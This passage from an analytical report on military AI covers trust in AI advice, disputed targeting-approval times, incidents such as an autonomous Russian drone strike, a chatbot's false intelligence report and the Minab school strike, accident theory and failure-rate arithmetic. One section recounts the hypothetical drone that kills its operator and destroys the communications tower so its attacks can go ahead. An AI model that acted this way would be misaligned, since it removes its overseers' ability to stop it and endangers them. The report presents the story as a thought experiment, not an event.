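This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's errors. Soldiers could trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still approve most of the wrong targets the software suggests. Participants in an experiment also don't face pressure from a commander waiting for the next strike.

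Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high. The paper says it counted cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its total of 516 is close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. That number is about 524, because 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine versions of a round. The paper's total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept his answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

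The harm caused by aversion to a machine's advice depends on the advice. An officer who wrongly rejects a proposal to attack a real tank leaves a tank that may kill soldiers on his own side, while one who rejects a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian may kill everyone on board. The crew of the Vincennes may have made the second kind of error when they misread or disregarded the data from Aegis.

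### The dispute over approval times in Israel

Reports about Israel's targeting software in Gaza made approval times a public issue. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender software proposed. Hehir likewise writes that operators took "mere seconds". At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, 15 times as many as the time budget allows.

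The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database and that military directives require analysts to examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that targets were approved within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a 2024 Washington Post investigation and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They make this point only in a footnote, so it doesn't settle the matter.

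Both accounts could be partly true. A directive that requires independent checks doesn't show how long officers spent on them, and the 20 seconds may have covered only the final step, after other people had done the analysis. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer checks would not have solved the main problem. An officer with five minutes to check each target could still approve many wrong ones if his commanders had told him to accept weak evidence.

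### Do the proposed remedies work?

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and Hawley's experience with Patriot also supports deeper training. But Horowitz and Kahn's results raise the possibility that a short introductory course could do harm, by giving soldiers enough knowledge to trust AI but not enough to doubt it. Their study compared different people at one time, so it can't show what happens as one person learns.

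Interfaces that show uncertainty or explain a recommendation change what people do. Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. But the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the description influenced the cadets without helping them. The same could happen with a real weapon if its confidence score is wrong, as it was for the Air Force's experimental missile recogniser.

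In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in software and trust in officers. That is an improvement if the software is right, but it could lead to more wrong approvals if it isn't. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier work in which explanations led some people to defer blindly. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, which reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants gave an answer first, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed.

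**A second source** helps only if it is independent. The second Patriot battery that reported the same false missile probably wasn't independent, and a second person may not be either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated cues followed wrong ones more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less before deciding. None of these experiments tested a second-source rule for targeting, but they suggest that the second checker should use a different sensor and not see the first answer.

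The main argument for **limits on tempo** is that the more attacks a person has to approve in an hour, the less time they have to check each one. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), which describes experiments on classifying simulated threats, notes that busy operators may skip steps or leave some objects unclassified. A limit has to allow enough time for a real check. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds per approval, which would still let one person approve 720 attacks an hour.

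A slower pace does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there in an hour. Delay is riskier when the target is a moving launcher, and a ship with missiles five seconds away can't wait at all. When a weapon has to react that fast, people have to do most of their supervising in advance, by deciding where, when and against what it may fire.

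## What has gone wrong with military AI so far?

Few accidents with military AI are publicly known. The best-known cases are three accidents with robot boats, a Russian drone that killed three people in a Ukrainian city, a chatbot's error that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship, and an American missile strike on a school. None is a clear case of a weapon attacking the wrong target because its software misidentified it, as when the invented drone attacked the combine harvester. Such errors may have been rare so far, or the people who could have reported them may not have seen them.

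### Robot boats

In August 2024 an autonomous boat hit a rowing scull in Baltimore, and the US Coast Guard issued findings on the collision in January 2026. The boat's maker, Maritime Applied Physics Corp. (now BlackSea Technologies), also builds the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot unmanned boat for the US Navy. The collision was a navigation accident, since the boat wasn't choosing anything to attack.

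The Navy had two accidents off California in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The unmanned vessel accelerated past the support boat, capsized it and threw the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy's preliminary explanation was that the vessel received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Navy spokespeople didn't answer when the reporter asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

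The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. A boat built by the company Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat ran into the side of the stalled boat at speed, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, which two of its sources verified.

The causes are much less certain. A single anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such breakdowns can occur even if each program works properly. For example, the autonomy software might record that a boat has stopped while the boat's own controls are still carrying out an earlier order.

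After the July crash, the Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause suggests officials doubted the software, but they have published no finding against it, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

Published accounts of the July crash also don't establish whether software or a person was steering the moving boat. The Maritime Executive identifies it from its appearance as a GARC, which can run autonomously or by remote control. If software was steering, it failed at the basic task of avoiding a stationary boat in front of it. If a person was steering, the crash shows almost nothing about AI except that the other boat's software had stalled it.

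Tests are meant to find such faults, and nobody was seriously hurt. But the GARC was already in full production at the time, with more than 100 delivered, and its possible missions include strikes. Reuters describes the crash as one of a series of setbacks for the Navy's autonomous boats.

### The drone attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

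In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, Kramer (2026) reports that people chose a petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there, but the software chose what to hit once the drone got close. Ukrainian officials and drone experts think it most likely chose the propane tanks.

The evidence that the drones were autonomous comes mainly from the wreckage of several of them, which had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. None of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals either. Neither fact proves much alone, because a pilot can steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no pilot.

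The onboard computers provide stronger evidence. The drones' Nvidia modules weren't encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. A drone that only flew to coordinates wouldn't need that code.

Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks. The Times photographed the modules inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the same computer could run ordinary last-mile software, so the photographs don't show whether a person or the drone chose the target. Readers have to rely on the officials' description of the code for that.

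The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes, although Kramer writes that a forensic team examined debris from the deadly strike. The two modules that reporters saw came from other drones. It's reasonable to infer that drones of the same type in the same campaign worked the same way, especially as Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. But no published account includes the fatal drone's camera footage or a record of what its software had locked on to.

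Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Both claims are only about Russia, and Ukrainian drones that chose their own targets may have killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, if Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten drones near Chasiv Yar is true.

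According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. The fatal error therefore seems to have been in steering, and the software probably didn't mistake people for propane tanks. It isn't clear whether the software, the weather or damage to the drone caused the steering error. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer that the drone had trained in virtual reality. A drone trained that way might well handle a real street badly, but nobody has shown that this is why it hit the wall.

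The three deaths were only partly an accident, because the attack was deliberate. The Russian operators presumably hit that wall by mistake, but software that worked perfectly would have blown up the propane tanks and might have killed more people. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has used these tests to attack civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. Anyone who sends explosives at a petrol station in a city can foresee that civilians may die, so the people who chose that target are mainly responsible.

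### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN broke the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* give this sequence from CNN's report:

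1. An analyst in a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an intelligence report, and sent it out.
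4. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft took off and boarding teams got ready.
5. Officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had produced its contents and had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

The third step probably made the error harder to catch, because a report in the usual format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. Commanders had no obvious reason to check this report more carefully than any other.

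One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second claim is a matter of opinion. The sources describe preparations to board the ship, so Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* overstates the incident by saying that US forces nearly attacked it.

The story is plausible, since language models are known to state false things fluently. But all of it comes from unnamed sources cited by one broadcaster, CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

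It's hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was without knowing what the cargo was. The chatbot may have hallucinated the nuclear parts. Or the manifest may have listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and the chatbot may have drawn the more alarming conclusion, as a hurried human analyst could have.

This was a near miss with decision-support software, since no weapon malfunctioned and nobody was hurt. People further up the chain caught the error, but only after aircraft were in the air.

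### The school in Minab

AI's role is most disputed in the deadliest case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

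Sources give slightly different death tolls. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the Minab prosecutor's count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Even with the unborn child included, the prosecutor's count has 121 children, two fewer than Bloomberg's minimum.

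The error began years before anyone used AI on the target. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main US targeting database listed the site as military. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and satellite images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

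The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also reports that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images. Perhaps the officials' images were older than reported, or not sharp enough to show a painted wall.

Questions about AI's role in the Minab school strike concern Maven, targeting software whose current version is made by Palantir. Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's internal inquiry say some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. Maven also helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The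 Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Zee News finds no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack itself. Both can be true, because software that draws up targets from a database that still lists a school as a military site will recommend the school even when it works as intended.

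Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports these functions. They suggest that an automatic check was technically possible before the strike, but not that Palantir had a duty to supply one.

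A person probably made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed so, but the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. If he is right, Minab resembles the case of the commander who destroys a clinic believing it is a headquarters. The UN mission judged the strike more harshly, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

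It's quite possible that the strike would have happened without AI, since the false entry was already in the database and human reviewers had missed it more than once. The best argument for partly blaming AI is that it let the military approve targets faster than people could check them, and gave staff a reason to think something else was checking. Bloomberg's sources support both points, but they also blame the staff cuts and the order for an overwhelming first assault, and no public evidence shows how much each factor mattered.

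### The drone that "killed" its operator

One of the most famous stories about military AI is about a simulation that never took place. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported remarks by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying enemy air defences. In his account, a human operator sometimes forbade an attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When it was told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

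The Air Force said that it had conducted no such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had been describing a thought experiment, and added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts the episode and notes that some critics of autonomous weapons kept citing it as a warning after the correction.

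The idea behind the story is sound. If designers train software by awarding points for destroyed targets but don't deduct any for harming their own side, the highest-scoring behaviour may be one they never wanted. But a thought experiment can't show that a real weapon would learn this behaviour, or that testers would miss it. The story therefore belongs with arguments about what could go wrong and isn't evidence of an actual failure.

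### What is missing from the public record

**Secrecy** hides much of the detail even in well-known cases. In October 2026 officials told Bloomberg that the Minab investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon publicly described it as ongoing. Advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar provision.

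Near misses are even easier to conceal, because they leave no bodies or wreckage to explain. The Chinese ship became news only because four people talked to CNN. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. The public has no way to find out how serious those earlier errors were.

Wood argues that outrage over failed tests makes this worse, because developers who expect punishment for mistakes will hide them. He gives the example of six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed at the international date line while crossing the Pacific in February 2007, apparently because the software couldn't handle the change of date. The pilots lost their navigation systems and some of their communications, but they got home and engineers soon fixed the fault. Wood suggests that a manufacturer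 afraid of losing the programme might instead have quietly kept its aircraft away from the date line. This is a good argument for disclosing test failures, but it depends on armed forces actually doing so. The Navy didn't say who or what had sent the command in the June boat accident, and it declined to comment on the July crash.

Public databases of AI incidents can't fill these gaps because they depend on press reports. The AI Incident Database's editors created *Incident 1561* (2026), on the capsized support boat, a year after the accident. The entry lists only DefenseScoop's article as a source, although the cause it gives matches Reuters' later account. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor with AI-written summaries. In Zaporizhzhia, people selected the petrol station as a target and the drone missed it, but according to OECD's *AI-Guided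 Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station".

Errors in combat are probably the largest gap in the public record. Ukraine has reportedly launched thousands of Hornet drones at Russian targets, and it is hard to believe that every one hit its intended target. According to its former defence minister, Ukraine has also tested drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks. But without a video link, operators have little idea what a drone hit, and Russia controls the ground where it lands.

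Investigators have no agreed way to **attribute a strike to AI**, even when they have the wreckage. This is partly because a drone that locks on to a target a pilot has chosen and one that chooses its own target can differ only in their software, with the same airframe, camera and computer, according to Hindustan Times. The software is usually lost when the drone burns. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could show reporters modules because some of the drones failed to explode, and could read the modules because they were unencrypted.

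The other part is a disagreement about which strikes count as attributable to AI. If the software has to malfunction, Minab doesn't qualify on the present evidence. If a recommendation from the software is enough, Minab qualifies, provided Bloomberg's report is right. If it is enough that people skipped a check because they trusted the software to make it, the inquiry's reported findings suggest that Minab qualifies. More data about Maven wouldn't settle which test to use, and two honest researchers could count the same strikes and reach very different totals.

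## How likely are accidents, and can they be avoided?

The public record contains too few accidents with AI-enabled weapons to estimate how likely they are. Researchers have instead borrowed theories from nuclear power, aviation and older weapons, but these conflict on whether a careful organisation can prevent serious accidents, and they give little idea of how many to expect. Although the accident rate is unknown, simple arithmetic shows that an error rate that sounds tiny can still produce many accidents.

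### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, looks back on the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Small failures are unavoidable in any large system. Designers and operators make mistakes, parts break, and the surroundings change.
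2. In a complex system, failures can combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can understand in time.
3. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, with no slack in which to stop it.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its operators are.

More safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that typical precautions can even create new kinds of accident. For example, the order to put Patriot's launchers on standby was meant as a precaution, but it contributed to the loss of the F-18.

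*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes how small failures combined at Three Mile Island. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. A pressure valve then opened as intended but failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators didn't find the closed valve for eight minutes, or the open one for two hours and 20 minutes.

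The conclusion that an accident will happen sooner or later doesn't establish how often accidents will happen. It is equally true of a system that fails once in ten years and one that fails once in 10,000 years, and a commander would treat the two very differently.

Perrow also uses "normal accident" more narrowly than many people who borrow the term. In his 2012 essay, it means an accident that happens although everyone tries very hard to be safe. Scharre treats the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima in Japan as a normal accident, but Perrow excludes it because the plant's owner admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. By Perrow's definition, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 probably don't qualify either, because the Army already knew about several of the faults. Hawley, the Army psychologist, called them "incidents waiting to happen", and Perrow uses nearly the same phrase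 for accidents that he blames on management.

Better managers could have acted on the warnings about Patriot, but good management won't prevent an accident that is normal in Perrow's strict sense. His remedy for such accidents is to split the system into modules so that a failure in one can't spread to the others. Where that is impossible and an accident could be catastrophic, he would give up the system.

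### Close calls with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives that revealed a series of close calls. *Limits of safety* (1995), his later conference paper, summarised why safety had limits. Backup devices often shared hidden flaws, so they could fail together. One failure quickly led to others. People with narrow interests in their own part of the organisation learned too little from accidents and near misses.

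*A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that the risk of an accident is not necessarily low just because no nuclear weapon has exploded in a populated area since 1945. It gives the example of a Thanksgiving turkey that a farmer feeds every day. The turkey has the most evidence of the farmer's kindness on the day before he kills it.

The close calls can also support a more hopeful view, since something stopped each one from becoming a disaster. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles. According to Scharre, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. If an autonomous weapon made a similar mistake, there would be no person in Petrov's position to catch it.

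### Why the same fault can do more harm

Scharre's report extends normal accident theory to autonomous weapons. Scharre accepts that they may go wrong less often than weapons with a human in the loop. His main concern is their "damage potential", the harm a faulty weapon can do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long it operates without supervision.

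His example is a set of weapons that attack radars. Suppose that they all have the same fault and sometimes mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one:

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has already located. A friendly radar is in danger only if it happens to be in the missile's view during that time.
- The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a friendly radar. It can still destroy only one.
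- A hypothetical armed drone that chose its own targets could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.
- The same drone with a human in the loop would ask before each attack, so its operator could stop it after one mistake.

A Ukrainian drone with last-mile autonomy resembles the HARM, and a Hornet resembles the Harpy if nobody confirms its target. Each can destroy only one thing, so a single faulty drone has little damage potential, but a fleet has far more. Scharre argues that armed forces should add up the damage potential of every weapon that runs the same software, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Perrow's remedy of modules only partly works for drones. They are separate machines, so one crash doesn't cause another, but a flaw in their shared software could make many of them fail.

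Scharre contrasts this with human error. People in the same situation reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make an identical mistake at once. Uniform training weakens this protection, as it did among Patriot crews who had all learned to trust the system, but even those crews did not all act alike. When the plane leading the lost F-18 also appeared as a missile on another battery's screen, the officers there waited and its pilot survived.

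### Can good organisations prevent accidents?

High reliability theorists are more optimistic. They studied organisations that have fewer accidents than expected, such as aircraft carrier crews, nuclear submarine crews and air traffic control centres. They argue, in Sagan's summary, that "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies". These organisations put safety first, train constantly, study small errors before they become large ones, and let experienced people on the spot depart from the rules when something looks wrong.

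UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) doubts that this would work for autonomous weapons, because armed forces always have other aims besides safety. A commander might forbid radio signals to preserve surprise, even though this prevents anyone from monitoring the weapon. The commander might also not want the weapon to be too predictable, since the enemy could then counter it more easily. Many of the military successes in this research, such as flying aircraft outside combat, came from activities where other priorities competed less with safety.

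A carrier crew also knows when a landing goes wrong and can learn from it, while the users of a drone with no video link often can't.

The Patriot accidents are weak evidence that complex weapons will fail whatever an army does, because the Army didn't behave like a high reliability organisation. Hawley reports anecdotes of near friendly fire in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Nothing came of these incidents, and the Army grew complacent. It then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. A high reliability theorist would have predicted the poor results in 2003.

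### Ding's argument about software development

Both theories are about what happens after an armed force receives a weapon. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the most important mistakes are often made years earlier. Military software has usually been developed through a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and soldiers can't try it properly until near the end. If they find a display confusing, changing it at that point is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps suggesting that 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions are made in the earliest design stage.

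One of his cases is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about who controlled which propeller. The steering controls were on touch screens, and the Navy hadn't consulted its own experts on how people use equipment when it modernised the system. When it surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

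Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, for which the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development team. The number of flights overloaded the software, but the team put fixes in place within 12 hours, using feedback from the people running the evacuation.

This is a persuasive account of why some software is dangerous, and it fits the clock error at Dhahran, where engineers understood the fault and had already written a correction. But it doesn't establish how often bad development leads to accidents. All four of Ding's cases are American, three of them are accidents, and many weapons built by the waterfall process presumably never had a serious accident. The Kabul software is the only success, and it scheduled aircraft rather than choosing targets.

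### What the theories predict for AI-enabled weapons

If Perrow is right, even very careful armed forces will have accidents, and linked systems such as swarms and networked air defences will be the most dangerous. His theory is about unexpected interactions between parts, so it fits a single cheap drone less well. When a drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, the failure of one component is enough to explain the error.

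High reliability theory implies that two armies could have very different accident rates with the same drone, depending on how they train people and respond to mistakes. Ding's account implies that the rate depends heavily on how the drone's makers developed its software. Ukrainian companies that work closely with soldiers and update their products quickly should then have fewer accidents than a contractor that spends ten years meeting fixed requirements. But soldiers are far more likely to notice and report when a drone misses a tank than when it hits the wrong vehicle out of sight, so quick updates could raise hit rates without reducing unintended engagements.

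American crews caused both accidental Patriot shootdowns in the 2003 war, but the available data can't settle whether American training was a factor. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American and 22 allied Patriot units in the war. If all 62 had been equally likely to cause each accident, both would have been American about 42% of the time, since (40/62)² ≈ 0.42.

The explanations are also compatible. Ding accepts that poor development can produce a complex, tightly coupled system and can leave good crews unable to run it safely.

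### When most of the objects are friendly

The theories don't predict how many accidents will happen. The error rates in the calculations below are invented to illustrate the problem and aren't estimates for any real weapon.

Suppose that an air-defence system classifies 100,000 radar tracks, of which 100 are hostile. It recognises 99% of the hostile tracks and raises a false alarm for 1% of the friendly ones:

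- Hostile tracks flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Friendly tracks flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Share of flagged tracks that are hostile: 99 / 1,098 ≈ 9%

The maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, even though about ten of every 11 alarms would be false. If the system fired at everything it flagged, it would attack about ten friends for every enemy.

This happens because hostile tracks are so rare. If 500 out of 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same software would flag 495 hostile tracks and only five friendly ones. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without a description of where the weapon will operate. A drone that performs well over a battlefield full of enemy vehicles could perform terribly over a town, even if the model recognised each kind of vehicle equally well in both places.

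The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles in 2003 among some 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly 4,000 flights for each missile. A 1% false alarm rate across those flights would have meant 410 false alarms. Patriot's error rate per flight was far lower than that, but still not low enough to prevent accidents.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers now run a weapon 300 times and it never attacks the wrong thing. This seems impressive, but a weapon with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time:

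- 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of failure-free trials, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Even these limits hold only if the trials resemble real use and nobody updates the model afterwards. UNIDIR reported that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres in road tests by 2016, and that the company still wanted considerably more testing before production. An equivalent programme for a weapon is hard to imagine, because it would need realistic targets, bystanders and an enemy trying to confuse the weapon.

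Inspecting software can't fully replace testing it. Scharre cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of ordinary commercial code, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous checks. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but a harmless error can become harmful, as Patriot's clock error did after someone partly fixed it. NASA removed every known error from the space shuttle's software, but the software had only about 500,000 lines and the work took teams of engineers. Neural networks also add mistakes that don't appear in any line of code.

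### How rare failures add up

If a weapon fails once in every 10,000 uses, an army that uses it 100,000 times should expect ten accidents. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. If one in ten had AI guidance, Ukraine would reach 100,000 uses in less than four months.

If the failures are independent, the army will have about ten accidents in every 100,000 uses, and the chance of having none is only about one in 22,000. Its officers will see that something is wrong and can ask for a better model.

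A shared flaw may give no such warning, sometimes for years, as with the 1,000 identical drones. Suppose the army uses 100,000 weapons a year, all with the same flaw. Each year there is a one-in-200 chance that something, such as a new kind of camouflage or a bad update, triggers the flaw and makes 2,000 of the weapons attack the wrong things. The average is still ten accidents a year, because 2,000 / 200 = 10. But there is a 95% chance of no accidents in ten years, or a million uses.

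Independent failures are easier to measure and reduce than shared ones, so a fleet's safety record could improve while the risk of a mass failure stayed the same.

The Defense Science Board used the same reasoning about exposure to explain Patriot's friendly fire. With 60 fire units deployed and 41,000 flights, it estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so "even very-low-probability failures" could cause an accident. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. The true number is uncertain because many units were too far away to observe most flights, but a unit could also observe the same aircraft many times. At 2.46 million observations, a failure rate of one in a million would produce between two and three accidents, compared with the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down.

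### Accident counts and forecasts

The Patriot's accident rate also depends heavily on what one divides by. Scharre counts two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable". Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, because he includes the F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot battery. The same two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000 when divided by coalition flights, and less than one in a million when divided by 2.46 million possible observations.

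These rates are all correct, but they are relevant to different decisions. A commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot that has just fired needs the rate per engagement, while a pilot deciding whether it is safe to take off needs the rate per flight. Manufacturers will prefer to cite the lowest rate.

Calculating an accident rate for AI-enabled weapons requires both the number of accidents and the number of uses, and the public usually has only one of these. Reports describe three accidents with robot boats, but not how many trips such boats made. Three accidents would be alarming if the boats had made 300 trips, but not if they had made 300,000. A defence source claimed that Ukraine's Hornets had been launched more than 10,000 times, but nobody has published a count of how many hit the wrong target. Reported incidents could rise because the weapons are getting worse, because armed forces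 are using more of them, or because journalists have become better at finding out about incidents.

Forecasters have predicted the kinds of accidents better than the number. An Army investigator told Hawley that his 1992 paper on automation had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the 2003 war. Hawley had described how crews would come to trust the system too much, but that description doesn't give the odds of a shootdown in a given month.

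In 1984, Perrow expected a major accident at a nuclear power plant within ten years, and the Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986. But Perrow himself blames Chernobyl on bad management, not on the unavoidable interactions his theory describes. Scharre calls accidents with autonomous weapons inevitable over a long enough period, but argues that designers often can't predict the rate because they don't know about the hidden ways a complex system can fail.

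### Fewer accidents per use, but more in total

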